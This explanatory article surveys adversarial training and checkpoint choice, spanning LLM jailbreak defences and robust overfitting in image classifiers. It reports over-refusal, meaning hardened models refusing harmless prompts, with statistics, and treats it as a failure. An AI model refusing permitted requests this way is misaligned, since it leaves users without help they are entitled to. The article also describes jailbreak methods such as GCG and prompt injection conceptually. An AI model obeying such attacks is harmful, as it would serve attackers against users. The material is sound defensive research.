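# Why robustness can fall late in the adversarial training of language models, and how to choose a checkpoint

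## Adversarial training of language models and the choice of a checkpoint

Adversarial training is a method of making a machine learning model harder to attack. Developers search for inputs that make the model fail, then train the model on those inputs until it handles them correctly. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers and later applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, where the failure is usually a harmful answer. Training takes many small steps, and developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. The last checkpoint is not always the one that resists attack best.

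A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on a smaller, more selective set of examples. This shifts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, towards the behaviour they want. That behaviour includes politely refusing harmful requests, such as a request for working malware.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, defines it as a transformation, in which the attacker rewrites the request so that the model complies. A judge, often another language model, then compares the answer with the original request. The judge does not see the rewritten version, because the rewriting may have disguised the intent. White-box attackers can inspect the model's weights. One white-box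 attack, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), uses the model's gradients to search for a string of tokens that brings out a harmful answer. Black-box attackers see only the model's replies and keep rephrasing the request until one version works.

A simple defence is to fine-tune a model on a fixed collection of known jailbreaks. Adversarial training goes further by repeatedly attacking the model as it changes.

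### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the method in the form that most later work uses, with one optimisation nested inside another. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, adapt it to language models. For a finite collection of harmful requests, their objective comes to this:

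$$\min_{w}\; \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R}\; \max_{p \in A(r)}\; S_w(r, p)$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights and $r$ for one harmful request from the collection $R$. The set $A(r)$ contains every prompt $p$ that the attacker can build from $r$. The function $S_w(r, p)$ gives the probability that the model, given $p$, writes an answer that helps with the original request $r$. The maximum is the attack, in which the attacker finds the prompt most likely to bring out a harmful answer. Summing these maxima and dividing by the number of requests, $|R|$, gives their average. The minimum is the training, which changes the weights to make this average as low as possible.

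Suppose a quiz chatbot must not reveal the answer to a riddle. An attacker can ask for the answer directly, ask in French, or have the chatbot complete the sentence "The answer is a ...", and these attacks work 5%, 20% and 60% of the time. The inner search picks the unfinished sentence. The outer update trains the chatbot to decline it, which lowers that attack's success rate to 10%. But the same weights govern the replies to all three prompts, so the other rates change too, and the French version might now work 25% of the time. The next search finds the French version, the next update trains against it, and the loop continues until no way of asking works often.

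Real attackers cannot list their options like this because there are too many possible prompts. The inner search therefore finds a bad prompt, but not necessarily the worst one. The outer half is also approximate. As Akhondzadeh and colleagues point out, developers typically train the model to write one prescribed refusal, and a model can learn that sentence without learning to avoid every harmful answer. The training loss can therefore keep falling while attacks that the search missed work as well as before, or better.

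### Why attack success alone cannot rank checkpoints

Researchers usually score a hardened model by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which a specified attack gets the model to comply, according to a specified judge. Robustness to that attack is one minus the ASR. Calling a model 95% robust makes no sense without naming the attack and the judge, because either can change the number a lot.

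The number of tries is part of the attack. Akhondzadeh and colleagues sent 100 plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to an undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct model 1,000 times each, and 37 of the requests drew at least one harmful reply. As for the judge, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test in which a model answered 50 harmful requests 100 times each. A judge that looked for stock refusal phrases reported a 100% attack success rate, because every request had at least one answer without such a phrase. The author's own informal reading of the answers put the rate at about 42%. Even careful judges need a rule for botched answers. The widely used benchmark *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) counts an answer as a success for the attacker if the model clearly tried to do the harmful thing, even if the code it wrote does not run.

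A model can also get an ASR of zero by refusing every request. A quiz chatbot that replies "I can't help with that" to every message will never reveal the riddle, but it will also never tell anyone when the quiz starts. The min-max formula does not penalize this unhelpfulness because $R$ contains only harmful requests, so constant refusal is a perfect, though degenerate, solution to the problem as written. An image classifier can't succeed by always giving the same answer, because in the formula of Mądry and colleagues every image comes with its correct label, and a classifier that labels everything a cat gets all the dogs wrong.

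Adversarial training can make language models refuse harmless prompts too. Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for one round with and without a utility loss, a training term computed on ordinary data to preserve helpfulness. The model answered 75.6% of a set of harmless prompts with the term and none without it. They also tried a plainer training method, for which the utility loss was not enough. After three rounds, no attack succeeded on the training requests, but the model answered only 9 of the 250 harmless prompts (3.6%).

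Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote those 250 prompts for *XSTest* to resemble dangerous requests while being plainly safe, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke. Refusing such a request is over-refusal, and benign compliance is the share of harmless requests that the model answers. *XSTest* separates full refusals from partial ones, in which the model objects and then answers anyway. Llama 2, with its original system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. Studies differ on whether they count partial refusals against the model, and *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) does.

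Helpfulness is how well a model answers legitimate requests in its normal chat format. It is broader than benign compliance, because a model can comply with every request and still answer badly. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other. The defender refused none of 100 everyday prompts, but its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality, fell from 7.42 to 5.50, and it refused more of the XSTest prompts. The choice of harmless prompts also affects measured compliance. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) found that a model hardened with R2D2, an early adversarial training method, refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?"

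A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one point in training. Someone who ranks checkpoints by attack success rate (ASR) alone may choose the one that comes closest to refusing everything. For this reason, developers commonly publish both a harmless-response rate and an over-refusal rate when they release a model. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025), for example, reports a harmless-response rate of 98.76% on requests that break the company's rules and an over-refusal rate of 0.08% on harmless requests.

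### The late decline and its possible causes

In some training runs, robustness rises quickly at first while helpfulness drops, because the model begins to refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones. The model then relearns to answer ordinary questions, but its robustness falls, so the final checkpoint is more helpful than an earlier one and easier to attack. If the early robustness came only from refusing nearly everything, losing it doesn't matter. But an earlier checkpoint may be the better model if the model had learned to recognise attacks and then partly lost that ability.

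Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) incidentally observed the robustness part of this pattern in *Command-V*. They fine-tuned two Llama models on harmful and harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, and measured the attack success rate (ASR) on 2,000 harmful prompts during training.

| Model | ASR before training | Lowest ASR at a checkpoint | ASR at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.30% | 5.65% | 12.20% |
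| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.85% | 21.05% | 28.55% |

With 2,000 prompts, the sampling error on each figure is about one percentage point at most, so chance in the choice of prompts does not explain rises of six or seven points. However, Wang and colleagues trained on stored jailbreaks and did not search for new ones during training, so this was not adversarial training in the strict sense. They also report over-refusal only before and after training, so it is unclear whether the low points were simply when the models refused most.

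Robustness does not always fall late in training. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, its compliance with benign requests fell from 84% to 25.6% by the third round, then rose to 31.2% by the fifth. Over those last two rounds, the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded kept falling, from 22% to 14%. The recovery amounts to 14 prompts in a single run, so it is only weak evidence that some helpfulness can return without a loss of robustness. Longer training can also reduce general ability rather than robustness. *RAISED* (2026) compares 313 and 625 training steps of a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. On one model, the extra steps increased robustness but reduced general ability. On two others, they mostly reduced ability and added little robustness.

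Where robustness does fall late, there are four candidate explanations:

- The model may have overfitted to the training attacks, learning to refuse those particular prompts while its resistance to unseen ones decays, a pattern that researchers on image classifiers call robust overfitting.
- The attack pool may have gone stale, so that training continues on stored prompts that the model already resists and misses the weaknesses it has since developed.
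- The utility loss may have come to dominate, because a model that already refuses every training attack gets little further push from the refusal terms, and the pull towards answering then goes unopposed.
- The decline may lie in the measurement, through a noisy sample, an erratic judge or a stronger attacker at the later checkpoints.

These can operate together, and they need different fixes. For instance, more varied attacks would help with overfitting but not with an erratic judge.

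### Prompts for training, choosing and testing

Choosing a checkpoint takes three separate sets of prompts. The model learns from the training prompts, and the developers compare checkpoints on the validation prompts. They keep the test prompts aside until they have chosen a checkpoint, then use them to estimate how good it is.

Validation and test sets are kept separate because choosing a checkpoint by its score tends to make that score look better than it should. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true ASR of 10%, and each is measured on 100 requests. Chance typically moves a reading by about three points, and if the errors are independent, the lowest of the ten readings will usually be near 5 or 6%. A team that picks that checkpoint and publishes that reading will report roughly half the true ASR. Mazeika and colleagues therefore divide their 510 harmful behaviours into 100 for validation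 and 410 for test, and forbid tuning on the test set. They also supply a different judge for each set, since a method that developers tune against one judge may come to exploit that judge's mistakes.

A team about to release a hardened model has to choose one of its saved checkpoints. *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes such a choice for models trained to give decoy answers to attackers who strip out their refusals. The team had set a limit of 0.10 on its measure of benign refusals. For the largest model, the checkpoint from the fourth round of training scored 0.118, so the team rejected it and chose the one from the third round, which scored 0.085. The uncertainty interval around 0.085 extends to 0.111, so the chosen checkpoint may also be over the limit.

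A reviewer who reads a published ASR has to consider how the checkpoint behind it was chosen. Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained their Llama model for ten rounds and report the seventh, which had the lowest ASR of the rounds they fully evaluated. They rightly kept their training requests separate from their evaluation requests. But they used the same 100 requests to compare the rounds and to calculate the reported ASR of 8%, so that figure is probably slightly too low. The rival defence in the same comparison scored 47%, and selecting the best round could not plausibly explain so large a gap. If the rival had scored 11%, the reviewer would have good reason to ask for results on a new set of prompts.

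## Robust overfitting in image classifiers

In ordinary deep learning, training for too long rarely does much harm. A network can fit its training images almost perfectly without getting worse on new images, and may even improve on them. Developers therefore tend to train until progress stops and keep the final model. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that in adversarial training the final model can be less robust than an earlier one. In their runs, robustness on new images peaked partway through training and then fell, while robustness on the training images kept rising. They called this robust overfitting.

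### Best and final checkpoints

An attack on an image classifier changes the pixels slightly so that the model picks the wrong label. Rice and colleagues used two kinds of limit on the size of the change. An ℓ∞ limit lets the attack shift every colour value by up to a fixed amount, which was 8/255 of the full colour range for the smaller datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. An ℓ2 limit caps the overall change, measured as a straight-line distance, so the attack can shift some values more if it shifts others less. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a small random change and takes several steps that increase the model's loss, pulling the change back inside the limit after each step.

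The experiments used four standard image collections: SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes), and the much larger ImageNet. The researchers trained networks from scratch on the three smaller collections, with 200 epochs, or passes through the data, in the CIFAR runs. For ImageNet, they continued the adversarial training of published models. The table gives the robust test error, the share of attacked test images that the model mislabels.

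| Dataset | Attack limit | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞ | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 63.0% | 94.8% | 31.8 |

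The final figures are averages over the last five epochs. The lowest figures are the best of many measurements on the test set, so they slightly understate the error. This hardly matters on the smaller datasets, where the error varied by less than half a point over the last five epochs. The ImageNet results are noisier. Under the ℓ∞ attack, the final error had a standard deviation of almost nine points, so part of the 22.8-point rise may come from a single epoch whose error was low by chance.

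On CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean (unattacked) images gave little warning that robustness was falling. Between the most robust checkpoint and the end of the ℓ∞ run, clean error fell from 13.9% to 13.4%, so a developer who watched only clean accuracy would have thought the model was still improving. On ImageNet, clean error rose from 37.0% to 50.5% in the ℓ∞ run, so those models were getting worse on both clean and attacked images.

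The finding also changed how researchers read earlier results. TRADES, a 2019 method from Zhang and colleagues, trains on a loss with one term that rewards the right label on the clean image and another that penalises any difference between the model's outputs on the clean and attacked images. Zhang and colleagues had reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which looked like a substantial advance over plain adversarial training. When Rice and colleagues reran TRADES to the end, its robust error rose from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 50.6%. The best checkpoint from their run of plain adversarial training, with the same network design and attack, had an error of 42.3%, so most of the apparent advance had come from stopping training near its best checkpoint.

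### The learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. In the CIFAR runs, Rice and colleagues started it at 0.1 and divided it by ten at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Robust test error fell sharply just after the first cut, then began to climb.

Robustness still fell eventually under smoother schedules, including one that lowered the learning rate in small steps over 500 epochs. The best checkpoint under each smoother schedule was also worse than the best one under the abrupt schedule. On SVHN, where training began at a rate of 0.01, robust error started to rise before the rate was lowered. A low learning rate therefore seems to be enough for robustness to fall, whether training starts at that rate or reaches it suddenly or gradually.

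Network size made less difference. Doubling the width of the CIFAR-10 network reduced the best robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final robust error from 51.4% to 48.8%, so the final error was still seven points higher than the best.

### Stopping early

Rice and colleagues had picked these best checkpoints by their test error, so they repeated the experiment with a smaller network and held out 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images as a validation set. The checkpoint that did best on the validation set had a robust test error of 46.9%, 0.2 points higher than the 46.7% of the checkpoint that did best on the test set. An error rate measured on 1,000 images has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, but a validation set of that size is good enough when the decline in robustness it has to detect is several times larger.

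None of the usual methods for preventing overfitting did as well by the end of training. Cutout, which blanks out a patch of each training image, finished at 48.8%. Mixup, which blends pairs of images, finished at 49.1%, and ℓ1 regularisation, which penalises large weights, finished at 53.0%. Stronger settings could stop the decline, but only by restricting the model so much that it never became very robust.

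Extra data was the exception. Adding 500,000 images labeled by another classifier reduced the best checkpoint's error to 40.2%. The average over the last epochs was higher, at 47.1%, because the error fluctuated between epochs within a range of almost ten points. Robustness didn't decline steadily in that run, but the choice of checkpoint still mattered a great deal.

*Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) notes that the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy is often not the one with the best clean accuracy. Stopping early for robustness may therefore lower accuracy on ordinary images by a few points.

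### Why robustness on new images falls

Researchers have offered four main explanations. From here on, the figures are robust accuracies (the share of attacked images that the model labels correctly), because most later papers report those.

**Too little data.** Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, had already trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified almost all attacked training images correctly, but only 47% of attacked test images, compared with about 87% of clean test images. They proved that such a gap can arise even in a simple setting with two classes of points in $d$ dimensions. Each class is a round cloud, one centred at $\theta$ and the other at $-\theta$. Each coordinate of $\theta$ is about 1 in size, and the noise in each coordinate is much larger, about $d^{1/4}$. A single labelled point is still enough to classify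 new clean points with 99% accuracy, because weak evidence from many coordinates adds up.

Small attacks add up too. Suppose the classifier averages $n$ labelled points to estimate $\theta$ and scores a new point by how well it lines up with that estimate. A typical score is about $d$. Each coordinate of the estimate is off by about $d^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$, and an attacker who can shift every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ can exploit all $d$ errors at once. That lowers the score by roughly $\varepsilon\, d^{5/4}/\sqrt{n}$. The classifier survives only if this is smaller than $d$, which requires

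$$n \gtrsim \varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d}$$

For a fixed $\varepsilon$, a problem with four times as many dimensions needs about twice as many examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do better than this by more than a logarithmic factor.

This accounts for a gap between training and test robustness, but it does not explain why the gap opens late or why test robustness falls instead of leveling off. The training data clearly matter, since Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, found that the decline on CIFAR-10 disappeared completely when they added 500,000 images with machine-assigned labels. The labels may not be essential. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the robust error into two parts, and one of them, whether an attack changes the prediction,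 can be reduced without knowing the correct label. However, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that in some simple models extra data at first widens the gap in test error between robust and standard classifiers.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* that a model eventually memorises overconfident labels on hard examples, and that this damages its robustness on new images. A training label normally puts all its probability on one class. If a blurry photograph of a cat already looks a little like a dog, an attack may make it ambiguous, but the label still puts all its probability on "cat". Networks have the capacity to memorise such labels, since one trained with TRADES reached nearly 100% training accuracy under attack even when the researchers had assigned the labels at random.

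Two further results support their account. First, robust overfitting did not appear when the attack limit was small, as expected if larger attacks make the labels wrong. Second, when the researchers ranked the training images by loss for two independently trained networks, the rankings had a correlation of 0.85 (Kendall's coefficient, where 1 means identical order). How difficult an image is therefore depends largely on the image itself rather than on chance differences between training runs. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) makes a related case, and describes robust overfitting as the early part of a longer curve in which test error rises and later falls again.

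Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on timing. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, they followed the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 training images through a run. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, robust accuracy on the hard images began to rise and test robustness began to fall quickly. Accuracy on the easy images did not change. In another experiment, they removed the hard images after epoch 100, and the model was more robust on test images than one that kept them. This is stronger evidence than the accuracy curves because the experiment changes only the suspected cause.

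Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, attribute robust overfitting to an imbalance in the min-max objective, where the attack raises the loss and training lowers it. The two are balanced at a high learning rate, but at a low rate training can fit fine local detail and becomes too strong for the attack. When they never lowered the rate, robust overfitting did not occur before the run ended. When they moved the drop to a different epoch, overfitting began at that epoch, and larger drops made it worse.

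They also describe how learning to classify attacked training images correctly could make a model less robust on new images. A classifier relies partly on faint patterns that are associated with a class but that an attack can easily add or remove. Suppose the attack adds a faint dog pattern to a training photograph of a cat. At a low learning rate, the model learns to label this image a cat despite the dog pattern, and so learns that the pattern can mean "cat". An attacker can then make the model label a new photograph of a dog as a cat by strengthening a dog pattern already in it, which is easier than adding a cat pattern.

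If this explanation is right, a model trained on images of cats that it once mistook for dogs should later mistake test images of dogs for cats. Wang, Li and colleagues found that correlation, which grew after the learning rate dropped and stayed near zero in runs without a drop. They also tested later checkpoints on attacked images that the model got wrong at epoch 60. Those from runs without a drop got fewer than a quarter of the images right, while those trained after a drop got most of them right, as they would if they had memorised them.

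**A sharp loss surface.** The loss surface is flat around a model's weights if small changes to them barely alter the loss, and sharp if such changes raise it a lot. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) measures sharpness by changing the weights in random directions and generating new attacks against the changed model. In one CIFAR-10 run, the surface was flat until test robustness peaked at epoch 103, then grew steadily sharper. By epoch 200, the model resisted attack on 84% of the training images and 43% of the test images.

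Sharpness tracks the gap between training and test robustness well. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) also studied this link. But a flat surface does not guarantee a robust model. In the 2020 comparison of training methods, the early-stopped model had the flattest surface but not the best test robustness, because it had not yet learned enough from the training images.

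These explanations mostly fit together. A shortage of data makes memorisation possible, the model memorises the hard images, the low learning rate lets it do so, and the sharp surface describes the result in terms of the weights. The explanations partly conflict over the strength of the attack. If stronger attacks simply make more labels wrong, overfitting should keep getting worse as the limit grows, but Wang, Li and colleagues found that it got worse up to a limit of about 10/255 and then eased. They attribute this to very strong attacks stopping the model from fitting the training images. That could also be consistent with the label explanation, since a wrong label does no harm if the model never memorises it.

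*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes robust overfitting to the training objective. It argues that earlier work mitigated the problem without tracing it to a basic limitation of adversarial training. In the usual objective, the attacker maximizes the same loss that the model minimizes. The paper instead gives them different losses and reports that this removes robust overfitting in its experiments.

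### Later remedies

Wang, Li and colleagues compared several remedies on the same small network, trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10. They used a validation set to choose the best checkpoint and tested it with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks.

| Training method | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Clean accuracy, final | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, final |
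|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 81.61% | 84.67% | 47.51% | 42.31% |
| Weight averaging | 83.50% | 84.94% | 49.89% | 43.83% |
| Learned smoothing | 84.06% | 84.48% | 49.82% | 49.37% |
| Temporal ensembling | 82.04% | 82.59% | 50.12% | 49.09% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 81.11% | 80.62% | 50.09% | 49.85% |
| ReBAT | 81.86% | 81.91% | 51.13% | 51.22% |

Weight averaging keeps a running average of the model's weights and uses that average as the finished model. After each training step it computes

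$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the current set of weights, $\theta'$ is the average, and $\tau$ is a number just below 1. In the table it improves the best checkpoint by more than two points and does nothing to stop the decline. Rebuffi and colleagues explain why: the average gradually forgets old weights. With their setting of $\tau = 0.999$, it mostly reflects the last thousand or so steps, which in their CIFAR-10 runs is about ten epochs. Once the model has been overfitting for longer than that, the average consists of overfitted weights.

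Averaging checkpoints works better when another technique prevents the decline in robustness. Rebuffi and colleagues combined it with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, and the averaged model kept getting more robust throughout training. Their best model reached a robust accuracy of 60.07% without outside data. Rice and colleagues had found that similar techniques added nothing to early stopping. Both results can be true because CutMix alone barely raised peak robustness, but it kept the later checkpoints robust enough to be worth averaging.

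Learned smoothing, introduced by Chen, Zhang and colleagues in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, combines weight averaging with softer training targets. The targets come from another trained model's outputs, so the network isn't trained to be completely certain about every image. Across several datasets and attacks, the method raised clean accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68 points and robust accuracy by 0.22 to 2.03 points. Dong and colleagues use temporal ensembling for a similar purpose. It penalises the model for moving away from its average prediction in earlier epochs, which discourages sudden confidence about a hard image.

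Adversarial weight perturbation attacks the weights as well as the images. At each step it looks for a small change $v$ to the weights $w$ that makes the adversarial loss $\rho$ as high as possible, and trains the model to do well in spite of it:

$$\min_{w}\; \max_{v}\; \rho(w+v), \qquad \|v_l\| \le \gamma\,\|w_l\|$$

The limit applies separately to each layer $l$, and $\gamma$ is a small fraction, typically below 1%. Perturbing the weights pushes training towards flat regions of the loss and adds about 8% to the running time. In the original experiments on CIFAR-100, robust accuracy fell from 27.22% to 20.82% with plain adversarial training, but only from 30.71% to 30.28% with weight perturbation. On SVHN, robust accuracy with weight perturbation still fell from 59.12% to 55.87%.

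Wang, Li and colleagues' own method, ReBAT, lowers the learning rate less sharply and keeps the model's predictions close to those of its averaged copy. Its lead of about one point in their own comparison is weak evidence that it is better than the other methods. There is stronger evidence that the decline in robustness can be reduced, since four quite different methods all cut it from five points to about one or less.

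The largest gains came from more data. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained on both real and generated images, and robust overfitting disappeared. A large network reached 65.54% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one million generated images, 67.92% with five million and 70.69% with fifty million, and its clean accuracy also rose. The runs with more images were also longer, so the extra images do not account for all of the improvement.

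Robust overfitting still occurs in ordinary adversarial training. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reproduced it on CIFAR-10 at attack limits from 2/255 to 8/255, and robustness declined more steeply at the larger limits. The paper proposed another explanation, based on how the model uses the features of different classes. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists robust overfitting among the field's persistent difficulties. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls it a central failure mode and says that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve it.

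### Catastrophic overfitting

Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure from robust overfitting, despite the similar name. It can occur when developers train with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which is faster than PGD because it attacks each image in one step instead of many. *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* (2020) describes how such training can suddenly fail partway through, when the model has learned to beat the one-step attack but has almost no defence against a stronger one.

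Rice and colleagues give a simple way to tell catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting. In catastrophic overfitting, the model has overfitted to a weak attack, so a stronger attack succeeds even on the training images. In robust overfitting, the model has overfitted to the training images, so it resists attacks on them but fails on new images, even against the attack used in training.

Collapse and robust overfitting can occur separately. When Rice and colleagues used FGSM with a large step size, their model eventually collapsed. A smaller step size prevented the collapse, but robust test error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8% over 200 epochs. They avoided both problems by training for only 50 epochs on a schedule that raised the learning rate and then lowered it to zero. That run ended with a robust test error of 53.22%, about as good as the best checkpoint of the 200-epoch run. The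 number of epochs mattered, since a shorter run left the model undertrained and a longer one overfit again.

### What carries over to language models

All of these experiments used images, so applying their results to language models requires inference. Language models probably face the same shortage of data. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images were too few to prevent robust overfitting, and HarmBench contains only 510 harmful behaviours. If a developer trains repeatedly on a few hundred requests, a model with billions of weights could easily memorise them. Some requests will also be borderline, and training the model to flatly refuse each of these resembles using the overconfident labels that Dong and colleagues blame for robust overfitting.

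Language models differ from most of the classifiers above in their starting point. Most of those classifiers started from random weights and had to learn to recognise objects while also learning to resist attacks. A language model can already recognise most harmful requests before adversarial training begins, and may need only a small adjustment to refuse them when they are disguised. It could therefore generalise from far fewer examples. The ImageNet models had also been trained beforehand, and their robustness still fell badly. But that earlier training used the same images and the same task, so their results are weak evidence about a model with broad general training.

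Fine-tuning is also usually short. On CIFAR-10, robust overfitting typically began after about 100 epochs, and the 50-epoch run did not show it. A language model trained on each request only a few times may finish training before robust overfitting begins. The number of passes over each request therefore indicates the risk better than the number of training steps.

The biggest difference is the utility loss. TRADES also has a separate term for ordinary inputs, but both of its terms push the model towards the same label for the same image. In a language model, the refusal terms can push the model to refuse one prompt while the utility loss pushes it to answer a very similar one, so robustness could fall without memorisation. Under robust overfitting, the model keeps resisting attacks on the requests it trained on, so if those attacks start to succeed again too, the fall in robustness has another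 cause.

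## Evidence on how robustness changes during language model training

Researchers can see a late fall in robustness only if they test several checkpoints from the same run, including at least one after the peak. They also need to measure helpfulness at those checkpoints. Few studies of language models do both. Strong attacks on a chat model are slow and expensive, so researchers usually attack only the finished model.

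In *HarmBench*, Mazeika and colleagues report results for the finished R2D2 model, and there is no known published curve of its ASR and helpfulness over training. In *MIXAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) compared R2D2 with several newer methods, also as finished models. Their R2D2 model answered only 33.6% of the XSTest prompts, but that figure comes from the end of training, so it doesn't show whether the model refused even more prompts halfway through.

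Dékány and colleagues measured how robustness changes with the strength of the training's effect, rather than as training progresses. Their method stores what the model learns in a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, and they scaled the adapter's effect up or down after training. Attacks succeeded less often as they scaled it up, but beyond the normal setting the models began to refuse too many harmless requests. Training itself may take a different path through the weights, so robustness and over-refusal may not rise together in the same way.

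### A translation model that became easier to attack

*It's Morphin' Time!* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020) reports a case that resembles the late decline. Its attack, Morpheus, changes the forms of nouns, verbs and adjectives, so that "she has two cats" might become "she have two cat". Morpheus goes through a sentence word by word and keeps whichever form raises the model's loss most.

Running this attack on every training sentence would have taken too long, so the researchers counted how often the attack used each word form on their evaluation data, then randomly altered the training sentences in the same proportions. The training set contained each original sentence and four altered copies. They built this set before training and used it for four epochs.

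They tried the method on two models. One translates English into French, and its BLEU score measures how closely its output matches a human translation. The other, SpanBERT, finds the answer to a question in a passage or reports that the passage doesn't contain one, and its F1 score measures how much its answer overlaps with the correct one. In the table, the original attacks are the ones Morpheus found against the model before training, and the new attacks are the ones it found when run again on the trained model.

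| Test | Stage | Clean text | Original attacks | New attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (BLEU) | Before training | 43.16 | 20.57 | – |
| | After 1 epoch | 39.84 | 31.79 | 31.43 |
| | After 4 epochs | 40.60 | 31.99 | 30.82 |
| All questions (F1) | Before training | 87.71 | 73.26 | – |
| | After 1 epoch | 86.00 | 84.72 | 82.41 |
| | After 4 epochs | 87.08 | 85.93 | 84.71 |
| Answerable questions only (F1) | Before training | 88.52 | 69.47 | – |
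| | After 1 epoch | 86.80 | 85.17 | 82.76 |
| | After 4 epochs | 86.15 | 84.93 | 82.92 |

Before adversarial training, the attack cut the translation model's score by 52%. (The paper gives 56.25%, which does not match its own scores.) After one epoch, new attacks cut the score by only 21%, but the score on clean text had dropped by 3.3 points. After three more epochs, the model had regained 0.8 of those points but lost some robustness, with new attacks cutting its score by 24%.

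The effect is small, though. The loss rose from 21% to 24% of the clean score, but about half of that rise comes from the clean score improving. The score under new attacks fell by 0.6 points, in a single run with no error bars. The model's early loss of quality also was not over-refusal, because a translation model has no harmful requests to refuse.

The score on the original attacks rose slightly over the same three epochs, so a team that tested only with those attacks would have missed the fall.

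SpanBERT, by contrast, appears to have become more robust, but the evidence is weaker than its overall score suggests. Between the first and fourth epochs, its score on all questions rose on clean text and under new attacks. But on answerable questions, the score under new attacks barely changed and the clean score fell. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from questions with no answer in the passage, where declining to answer is correct. A model that had only become more likely to decline could produce the same scores.

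### Classifiers that kept improving

The strongest evidence against a general late decline comes from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. They converted language models into classifiers that choose between two labels, such as "spam" and "not spam". They adversarially trained models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters.

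Each round of adversarial training ran GCG against the current model to produce 200 new attacked examples, which were added to a stored pool. The model was then trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data, and a checkpoint was saved. GCG also became stronger during the run, as its search steps increased from 8 to 64.

Howe and colleagues found that on several tasks, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds of adversarial training. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size, and the gains carried over to a GCG attack with 128 steps. They tested on 500 attacked examples, so an ASR near 5% has a sampling error of about one percentage point, and a late rise of several points would have been noticeable.

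The researchers' attack success rate (ASR) counts only examples that the classifier gets right before the attack. A classifier that labelled everything "spam" would have an ASR of zero, as would a chatbot that refused every request. The researchers could rule this out because they also tracked accuracy on clean examples, which usually stayed level or improved.

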